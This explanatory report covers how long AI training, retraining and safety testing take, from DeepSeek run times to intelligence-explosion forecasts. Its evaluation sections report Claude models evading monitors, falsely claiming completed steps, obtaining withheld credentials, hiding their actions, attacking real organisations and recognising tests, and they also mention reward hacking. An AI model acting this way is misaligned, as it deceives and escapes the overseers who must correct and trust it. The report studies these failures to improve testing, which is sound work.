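Speculative decoding and chips with faster memory both shorten an episode. In speculative decoding, a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Cursor trained such an add-on to make Composer 2 faster for its users.

By a rough calculation, unlimited chips would have made R1-Zero's training only about twice as fast. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model with the same approach, it allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and used each round of answers for 16 updates. R1-Zero's training ran past 8,000 updates, so if it worked the same way, it needed at least 500 rounds. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and each round includes at least one answer of the maximum length, each round takes about 11 minutes, and 500 rounds run one after another take 91 hours on any number of chips. The real run took 198 hours on 512 chips. If the model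 wrote twice as fast, the 91-hour minimum would fall to about 46 hours.

The second part is the time taken by tools and tests. A coding agent compiles programs, starts databases and runs test suites, mostly on ordinary processors, so faster AI chips don't help much. AI-written code could shorten this time a lot, for example by splitting a slow test suite across several machines or storing results for reuse. Starting the simulated computers is already quick. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that each of Cursor's clusters can start more than 500 a second, so one cluster could start 100,000 in under three and a half minutes.

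The reward can also encourage shorter episodes. Cursor deducts a penalty for length that rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the model finishes easy tasks quickly but still takes time on hard ones. Under this penalty, Composer 2 learned to make several tool calls at once.

The rest of an episode is spent waiting for something outside the computer, such as a person's reply or a website's response. Faster chips and better code don't shorten these waits. The developer can leave such tasks out or simulate the person or website, though simulated users are less realistic.

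Suppose an hour-long episode has 30 minutes of writing, 20 minutes of tools and tests, and 10 minutes of outside waiting. If the model writes three times as fast and better code makes the tools and tests four times as fast, the episode takes 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 minutes. The episodes for a thousand synchronous updates would then take about 17 days instead of 42. Even if the writing, tools and tests took no time, the outside waiting would still take about 7 days.

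Longer tasks will lengthen episodes, and Cursor plans to train future versions of Composer on work that would take a person hours.

### Published run times

DeepSeek is unusual in having published both the hours and the number of chips for a full reinforcement-learning effort. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips, and DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, took about 80 hours on the same number. Run one after the other, they would take about 278 hours, or nearly 12 days. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports a total of 147,000 chip-hours, including 5,000 to create data for supervised training, and estimates the cost at $294,000. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model.

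For Composer 2, Cursor has published the length of a reinforcement learning step but not the number of steps or chips. At 5 to 15 minutes per step, an assumed 1,000 steps would take 3.5 to 10.4 days. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 36.0 for the model it started from, but that gain includes the effect of continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

Much shorter times come from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of how fast hardware can train a model to a set quality target. For the June 2026 round, NVIDIA lists a time of 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on 512 chips. The test involves no reinforcement learning. It uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, on data made from government reports (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing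 AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result*). The result shows how quickly modern machines can do the arithmetic of training when the data is already prepared.

NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in the same round, the cloud company CoreWeave brought DeepSeek-V3 to the quality target in 2.02 minutes using 8,192 chips, or about 276 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that DeepSeek's own pretraining of the model took about 2.66 million chip-hours, nearly ten thousand times as many. DeepSeek used older chips, but the difference is mostly because CoreWeave's run did far less training.

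| Run | Chips | Time | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 hours, reported by the developer | A model that learned to reason through hard mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 | 80 hours, reported by the developer | A reasoning model for users, with R1-Zero's training coming first |
| The 1,024-problem run by Li and colleagues | Fixed, number not given | 8.4 hours, measured | One 30-billion-weight model at about 77% on AIME |
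| MLPerf fine-tuning | 512 | 24 seconds, measured | A small set of added weights at a quality target |
| MLPerf DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 | 2 minutes, measured | A benchmark target, far short of a finished model |

The first two rows are the most useful guide for refreshing a large model. Both predate the latest chips and recent work on asynchronous training, so a developer with far more hardware could probably do the same training today in a few days or less. Developers may instead use the extra hardware for more training, in which case the run won't get shorter.

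### Failed runs and busy chips

Published training times usually describe the successful run. DeepSeek's total of 147,000 chip-hours, for example, excludes the experiments it ran before R1-Zero on a model with 30 billion weights, using a different type of chip. In another DeepSeek experiment, reward hacking made the reward keep rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. A developer who notices this late has to fix the scoring and repeat some of the training.

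Other failures come from imprecise arithmetic. Cursor found that a faster, slightly less precise way of dividing numbers made Composer's training break down after about a hundred steps. At 5 to 15 minutes a step, the problem takes 8 to 25 hours to appear. Finding the cause takes longer, though AI assistants might shorten that search considerably.

Hardware also breaks, so Cursor keeps spare machines running and saves unfinished episodes, including the state of the simulated computer, to avoid rerunning them after a crash. It reports that other parts of the system failed many times during the run, sometimes completely, without stopping the training job.

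Suppose a 7-day run has a 30% chance of failing at the very end, after which the developer has to start again. Getting a successful run then takes 7/0.7 = 10 days on average. With enough chips, the developer could start three runs at once. If their failures were independent, all three would fail only about 3% of the time. But runs often fail for the same reason. Three copies with the same scoring error will probably all fail, so it makes more sense to vary the settings or the scoring method between them. Saving checkpoints also helps, since the developer can go back to one from before the trouble started.

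Serving customers takes the same kind of chips as training. When few people were using the previous version of Composer, Cursor borrowed some of the machines serving it to help train Composer 2. Borrowed machines can generate episodes, because that work spreads easily over small clusters in different parts of the world. Computing the update needs one large cluster with very fast connections between the chips, and Dzhulgakov says a cluster twice the size would have been significantly harder to find. Cassano estimates that an efficient system needs only one chip generating episodes for every three computing updates. If so, borrowed machines can speed up only the smaller part of the work.

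A developer that lends chips to customers by day therefore has fewer chips for training, on average, than it has in total. If it trains on 10,000 chips at night and 5,000 during a 12-hour day, the average is 7,500, and a run that would take 100 hours on all 10,000 takes about 133. If the run is instead at its sequence floor, the developer can lend some chips to customers without slowing it down.

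## What changes when a new base model must be trained?

Reinforcement learning starts from an existing base model. To replace that base, a developer has to pretrain again, which takes months, while a post-training run can take days. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what a new base would add that further training of the old one couldn't.

### What post-training can add to an old base

Post-training can change a model a great deal, as DeepSeek-R1's gains in mathematics showed. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, accepts that a model pretrained on the whole internet may already contain every ability in some latent form. But in practice, he credits large-scale reinforcement learning with unlocking new abilities, such as checking answers and thinking for longer. He also says that post-training teams can test a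 change in days, while teams working on earlier stages can need months. Developers therefore often start with post-training and make deeper changes later.

OpenAI's releases follow this pattern. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 were incremental refinements on the same base. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, had a new base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* counts six versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under a year. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI went about 14 months between releasing new base models, while it released refinements every month or two.

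The new base's contribution is harder to determine. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the base contained perhaps two years of research, and that he expected it to solve harder problems and understand instructions and context better. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the largest gains in coding, computer use, office work and early scientific research. DataNorth credits the new training run with broader gains than the refinements had brought. But OpenAI had also been extending reinforcement learning to real-world work, including coding, and Dubois says people across the company made the model more efficient. The launch figures compare two finished products, so they don't isolate the effect of the base.

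The clearest reason to train a new base model is to change its size, which post-training normally leaves the same. Dubois says that larger models usually write fewer reasoning tokens and that engineers have more ways to run them efficiently. GPT-5.5 fits this description, since OpenAI says it matches GPT-5.4's speed per token and needs fewer tokens per task. If a developer only needs to add recent facts, it is cheaper to continue pretraining the old base, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

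Developers don't always disclose whether a base model is new. In September 2026, Stratechery asked Greg Brockman whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, had a new base (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He declined to discuss the model's internal details, but said it was the first OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 chips. That doesn't show the base is new, because a company could also use that many chips for a very large reinforcement-learning run.

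### How long pretraining takes

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of training times for notable models, leaving out models that a developer fine-tuned from an existing base. These entries show how the time and the amount of computation have changed:

| Model | Published | Estimated training time | Computation, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 0.015 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 1 |
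| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 17 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | July 2025 | 133 days | 0.13 |

Across all models in the dataset, run length has grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. For language models that were among the five largest at release, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models. However, the largest runs in the table stayed close to three months from 2023 to early 2025. If GPT-4's 95 days had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, a comparable run in February 2025 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as Grok 3's. Much of the growth since 2020 seems to be the jump from GPT-3's two weeks to GPT-4's three months.

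### Why runs last for months

A developer that gets more chips can finish the same training run sooner or train a larger model in the same time. Developers have mostly chosen the larger model. For example, training Grok 3 took 17 times as much computation as training GPT-4, but slightly less time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly concludes that larger clusters have most likely been the main source of growth in training computation since 2018, with longer runs and better hardware also important.

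Cutting a 90-day run to 30 days takes three times as many chips and three times the power, even if the work divides perfectly among the chips. Final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on computing, according to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company could move chips it uses for experiments to the final run, but it would have fewer new ideas to put into the next model.

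There is also a reason not to make runs much longer. Methods and chips keep improving, so a developer that waits can get more out of each day of training. Let g be the combined rate of improvement per year, on a logarithmic scale, and let T be the length of a run that has to finish by a fixed date. A longer run starts earlier and uses worse methods and chips, by a factor of e^(−gT). The useful training it delivers is therefore proportional to

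T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths kept growing on the trend since 2020, they would reach this length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

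The formula also suggests why a developer might choose a run much shorter than nine months. On the same budget, a three-month run delivers about two thirds as much useful training as a run of the best length, and a one-month run only about 28% as much. But the three-month run can start more than five months later and finish at the same time, so it can include five more months of research.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests this theory on past models. Their run lengths are consistent with all of the theory's upper limits except the shortest. But two of the theory's assumptions are false, and the data doesn't support its account of how researchers choose run lengths. The nine-month figure is therefore more useful as a rough limit than as an explanation of why runs take three months.

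The best length would be shorter if software improved much faster. Forethought's model of automated AI research, described next, assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every month. At that rate, and with the same hardware trend, the formula gives about six weeks.

### Would retraining stop progress from speeding up?

Training time matters a lot to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Better AI could find better training methods, which would produce better AI, without extra chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that each new generation would still need months of training. Tom Davidson tested this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note.

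Davidson uses a standard model of technological growth, in which each improvement takes more effort to find than the last, but better AI supplies more of that effort. With his median estimates, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

He then adds retraining as a second step that follows the research. If research becomes twice as fast but training doesn't, the overall pace less than doubles. To double it, the developer has to halve the training time as well.

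Davidson proposes using some of the software gains to shorten training runs. With methods that are twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time on the same chips. Out of six doublings in efficiency, five improve the models and speed up the researchers, and the sixth shortens the training run. The pace of progress therefore takes six doublings to double instead of five, so Davidson estimates that acceleration would take about 20% longer.

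The delay depends on how fast progress would otherwise accelerate. If software must double N times without retraining, it must double N + 1 times with it. That is 10% more when N is 10 and 100% more when N is 1, so retraining makes the most difference to the most extreme forecasts. Davidson also assumes that research stops while a model trains, though in reality the two overlap.

### A threefold delay in the spreadsheet

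Davidson's spreadsheet models show a much longer delay. They start just after a 100-day training run of 10^29 arithmetic operations has produced an AI that can do all AI research. Software is doubling every month or so, about ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote. In one spreadsheet, all the chips are used to search for better algorithms, and each discovery makes the AI more productive at once. In the other, half the chips are used for the search and half to train the AI continuously, so a discovery only helps through the training that follows it.

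In the second spreadsheet, progress is slow at first because new training adds to the 100 days' worth that the AI already has. Effective training (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) rises from 1 × 10^29 operations to 1.6 × 10^29 on day 60, 2.5 × 10^29 on day 100 and 13 × 10^29 by day 200. Davidson's text describes a hundredfold rise by day 200, but his table shows a thirteenfold one.

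The spreadsheets give the number of months until software "goes to infinity". Each doubling in the model takes less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. Real software would hit some limit first. All the durations in this table are outputs of a model with assumed inputs:

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
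|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the length of an intelligence explosion if the first training run lasts 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the first run lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless developers shorten their training runs before it begins or get large gains without retraining.

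The growth model and the spreadsheet give different results mainly because they assume different initial training times. In the growth model, developers shorten their runs as progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast, a run that takes 100 days today takes about 10. The spreadsheet assumes the same fast progress but keeps the run at 100 days, so training delays progress from the start. It also takes half the chips away from research. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the growth model if AI does so gradually.

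Epoch AI's data suggests that developers had not started to shorten their training runs by mid-2025. The largest runs still took about three months, and Epoch AI's fitted trend was upwards. This doesn't show that runs will stay long, because developers have little reason to shorten them until software progress gets much faster. But if software progress sped up that much within a few months, developers would start with something close to the 100-day case.

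### Can training be spread over enough chips?

Both of Davidson's models assume that developers can turn more efficient methods into faster training. He warns that if developers can't divide training among enough chips, retraining could slow progress much more than he estimates.

Pretraining, like reinforcement learning, has a minimum duration because its updates must run one after another. Suppose a 100-day run consists of a million updates, or one every 8.6 seconds. To finish in 10 days, each update would have to take less than a second. At Cursor's figure of 0.2 seconds to calculate and apply one update to a trillion weights, that step alone would take 2.3 days over the whole run. Larger batches could reduce the number of updates, but the saving shrinks above the critical batch size.

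Which floors fall depends on the kind of efficiency gain. If a new method lets a model learn the same amount from half the data, the developer needs half as many updates of the same size, and both floors fall. If the method only halves the arithmetic in each update, the work floor falls, but the developer still has to make a million updates one after another.

### Training each model from scratch

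In Davidson's spreadsheet, developers train a single model continuously, so it keeps all its earlier training. A new base model with a different size or design normally has to be trained from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, made a version in which developers have to train every new model this way, but gives no results for it.

Davidson's figures give a rough idea of the difference. By day 60, the algorithms in his spreadsheet are four times as efficient as at the start. If the developer then began a fresh 100-day run on half the chips, the run would use half as much computation as the original at four times the efficiency, so the model finished on day 160 would have twice the original's effective training. The continuously trained model passes that level before day 100. A fresh 50-day run would finish on day 110 with a model no more capable than the original.

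### Later estimates and objections

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* put the extra doubling into a larger simulation. It estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Including retraining hardly changed these estimates.

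| Progress within one year | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 17% | 19% |

The slightly higher figures with retraining are probably chance, since Davidson and Houlden's main results, also without retraining, are 57% and 18%. But there are two reasons to expect a small effect. Progress slows down in many of their simulations, and a developer can then allow longer training runs, which makes the slowdown gentler. Progress also accelerates only slightly with their median inputs. They calculate each doubling time from the last as

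next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where r measures how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, and p reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. With their medians of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Software would need about 20 doublings to double the pace, so one more adds only 5%. This doesn't match the figure of five that Davidson and Houlden still give as their rough median for N. With their most aggressive inputs, r = 3.6 and p = 0.6, the number is about 2.3, and one more doubling adds over 40%.

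Davidson and Houlden also note a more basic disagreement with Erdil and his co-author Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A tenfold improvement is only 3.3 doublings. If it takes five doublings of software for the pace of progress to double, the explosion would end before that happened, and the extra time for retraining would make little difference to the outcome.

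All these models let training time keep shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers what happens if each generation needs some minimum time instead. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes 10% less. Together, the generations would take no more than 1,000 days, however many there were. With a minimum of 20 days, every generation from the 17th on would take 20 days, so there would be about 18 a year. If each generation improved AI by the same factor, the growth rate would then be very high but constant until AI approached a limit.

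### What the models leave out

Some improvements don't need a new base, or any training at all. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools and quantization, which stores weights less precisely so that a model runs faster and more cheaply. A developer can apply these as soon as it finds them, and Davidson thinks that if the gains are large enough, they could allow very fast progress without training from scratch. His spreadsheet without retraining describes this case, so a developer with a mixture of gains might fall between 5 and 16 months in the row where software needs three doublings. Dubois describes post-training changes that take days, which suggests that many improvements could arrive between new bases.

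The models also leave out testing and release. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, make it safe or assess legal risks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a broader measure, the whole delay between an improvement in AI and the extra research that results from it. This includes any testing a developer does before letting a new model work on research.

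Testing a new base model can take longer than training it. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI waited six months before releasing it. Together with the 95 days of training, that is about 275 days. If OpenAI had cut the training to 10 days and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by less than a third. A company that wants AI to speed up its own research could use a model internally before the public release, but it would still have to decide how much testing the model needs before that internal use.

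## How quickly can a new model be evaluated and red-teamed?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to decide whether its staff could start using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an agent inside the company. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes what Anthropic tested in that time, what it found, and what it learned only later.

### Anthropic's 24-hour check

With earlier models, Anthropic allowed internal use as soon as a checkpoint did well enough in tests during training. Staff could then connect it to coding tools that run on Anthropic's own systems with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned model could do damage from the inside, so it kept the first usable version out of those tools for a day and let only a small group test it.

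Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. One was a large automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The team repeated the audit while suppressing the internal signs that the model suspected a test. Other assessments measured how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it was hiding dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down. The team ran the model on a week of real prompts from internal coding agents and reviewed its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

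The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The team had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model had refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. It also sometimes claimed to have done steps it had skipped and submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

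Internal use began on 24 February, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Some obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld, one published internal technical material, and one shut down other people's evaluation runs. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour window had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only through monitored internal use.

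Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long working sessions, where many of these problems arose, and the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need very many transcripts to see one. Restricting the model to a small group protected the company, but exposed the model to fewer kinds of situations than general use would. Because of the deadline, testers focused on the most blatant failures. Anthropic also thinks the team should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier checkpoint, to fix technical problems before the testing period began.

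More computing power would have helped only with the shortage of transcripts. The company chose the deadline and could have set it at a week. The small group of users is a harder problem, because letting more people use the model in more ways would have created the risk that the check was meant to prevent.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Those 42 days included several rounds of use, repair and renewed testing, because the company repeatedly changed the training in response to what it saw. The severe incidents came before some of its most effective changes.

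Anthropic said it would repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the real coding tools. However, the table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on such a check, so it is unclear whether the company ran one or for how long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, but doesn't give its duration.

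### How many clean trials does a rare fault need?

Suppose a fault appears independently in a fraction p of all trials. The chance of running n trials without seeing it is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident of catching a fault that common, testers need this chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

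After the check, Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos Preview and reported that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses from early versions, and Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version. The table shows how many fault-free trials it would take to rule out faults at those rates, and how long the trials would take if a developer could run 10,000 at once. That capacity and the length of each trial are assumptions.

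| Fault rate | Clean trials needed | With 10-minute trials | With 10-hour trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
| 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) | 1.5 million | 25 hours | 62.5 days |

With ten times the capacity, the times in the bottom row would fall to 2.5 hours and about 6 days. Money is therefore the main limit on short trials for rare faults, while long trials for very rare faults take a lot of both money and time.

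These numbers assume that no trial fails. If one does, the developer needs about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim, or roughly 47,000 instead of 30,000 for a failure rate of 0.01%. If the developer then changes the model to fix the fault, the count restarts from zero.

The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic tested updated safeguards for Mythos 5 against attacks hidden in web pages, using 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.23%. But attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to 3/129, or about 2.3%. The true upper limit lies somewhere between the two. To lower it, the company would need more scenarios, which take more work to create than repeat attempts.

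The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as one trial. Anthropic's percentages refer to single responses, and a long session can contain hundreds of them. Assuming 500 responses per session, a fault in one response in 500,000 would appear in about one session in 1,000, and 3,000 clean sessions would be enough to rule it out. Those sessions would still contain 1.5 million responses, so the amount of computation is the same. Long sessions are more useful if a fault mostly appears after hours of obstacles and failed attempts, because 1.5 million short conversations might never produce it.

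OpenAI's largest reported test of this kind is a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With 54,000 trials, a developer would very probably see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials, but would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 500,000.

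### When does a simulated trial count?

The rule of three applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in testing, and there are reasons to doubt that. In about 29% of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested.

In the simplest case, the model suspects at random that it is being tested, and always behaves well when it does. Then only 71% of trials count, so getting 30,000 useful ones takes about 42,000 in all. But the model probably suspects mostly the tests that matter, because situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving tend to look staged. If it suspects a test in 90% of those situations (an assumed figure), the developer needs 300,000 trials, and if it always does, no number of clean trials is enough.

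Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 is mildly reassuring. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, its behaviour didn't change dramatically, so Anthropic doubts that awareness of testing hides egregious misbehaviour in the situations its tests cover. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test more often than most earlier models did, and Anthropic found that different ways of measuring this awareness gave conflicting results.

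A model's failure in a simulation can also be hard to interpret. In several cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration mistake gave Claude models access to the real internet, and they attacked real organisations. Anthropic later simulated one of these attacks. Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems. Those statements are not very reassuring, though, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation during the real attack.

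Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. Anthropic used real codebases and working environments in some of its audits of Mythos 5, and reports that the model had trouble telling these from ordinary use. This is probably the best way to get stronger evidence from simulated trials, but it depends on records of how people used earlier models. People often give a new model new kinds of work, because they trust it with longer tasks and watch it less closely, and no records of that work exist yet.

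That is why Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists trial use by staff as evidence, alongside formal audits and the monitoring of training. Internal use tests the model on real work, but the evidence accumulates only as fast as people give the model work. If staff produce 100,000 sessions a week (assumed), 30,000 clean sessions take about two days and 1.5 million take 15 weeks. A fault may also do harm before anyone notices it.

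### The longest test sets the minimum

As with training, adding machines shortens testing only until it takes as long as the longest single test. Ten thousand ten-minute tests need about 1,667 machine-hours, so 1,000 machines finish them in 100 minutes. If the set also includes one 34-hour test, testing takes at least 34 hours, however many machines the developer adds.

According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude models reached real systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run doesn't fit into a 24-hour window, and someone has to read it afterward. A developer could reject a model early if the first hours went badly, but has to wait until the run finishes to accept one on the strength of a clean result.

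Testers can shorten the longest test by having the model generate text faster, as in training, or by starting partway through. Anthropic reran models from chosen points in the recorded incidents, sometimes editing the evidence the models saw to check whether their actions changed. If the important decision comes in hour 30, such a test skips most of the first 30 hours.

But this requires a recording of those hours, and for a new model the recording may come from a different model, so the new model continues from actions it might never have taken. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue a session that began with sabotage of research. Anthropic gave this result less weight because the testers, not the model, had supplied the opening. Having the new model run the whole session avoids this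 problem but saves no time.

### Tests that someone has to build

Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to an early version of Mythos 5 to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities, but couldn't find one. It told Anthropic that it would have to develop additional hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the company. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

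METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In May 2026, METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons reliably requires longer tasks, which are slow to make. Confirming that a task takes a skilled person 40 hours requires someone to spend a full working week on it. Several people can work on different tasks at once, but each 40-hour task still takes a week.

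Anthropic ran out of difficult tests in the same way. Its set of automated research tasks was meant to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Mythos 5 passed the human-performance threshold on all but one task, so the tasks can no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, along with the trend in its overall benchmark scores. When a quick test becomes too easy, the evidence that replaces it may take longer to collect.

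Replacing a test that has become too easy can take more than one attempt. Mythos Preview solved every problem in Anthropic's version of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic had already created a harder test from security flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, which version 148 had fixed. Each model got 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. Researchers then found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the test measured much less than its size suggested. They made a second version without those flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had pursued the two flaws in attempts that it couldn't finish.

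A test can also lose its value if a model has already seen the questions. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which warns that a model may score well on safety questions from its training data because it recognises them, and recommends new and varied test material. But evaluators have to write and check every new set of questions, and also run it on older models so that they can compare the scores.

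Sometimes the error is in the test setup. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In 2026, the company discovered that processor speed affected the result and that earlier runs had used whatever processor was available. It then retested ten models on a single processor type, with about 30 attempts each. The measured speedup for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 34.8 to 50.7 times, while that for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed. Machines can repeat 300 attempts quickly, but the mistake had affected every earlier run, going back to Claude Opus 4.

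Evaluation takes longer still when nobody knows which test is missing. None of Anthropic's earlier tests combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added a test with this combination, and expects that other gaps remain. AI help could make the new test easy to write, but Anthropic learned that it was needed only through an incident.

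The incidents have also made test preparation longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners to check that a cybersecurity exercise is solvable and that its network is sealed before they run it. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, ideally for an extended period. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own evaluations. Partners can do much of this once per environment, so it adds the most time to the first test in a new environment.

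### How much of the work has AI taken over?

AI already does most of the generating and sorting of tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. It also used a model to summarise several hundred thousand training episodes and rate how worrying each was. In the automated audits, an AI model plays the user and adapts to each answer, so the conversation can cover things that a fixed list of questions would miss. Kumari reports that Anthropic's November paper recommends this method, and that a simulated conversation should count as a failure if the model gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

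The audits produce useful measurements. Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and that behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. But the company's routine audits during training hadn't clearly shown the dangers that appeared in internal use, because they couldn't imitate long sessions on networked computers. Running the same audits faster would not have made those dangers any clearer.

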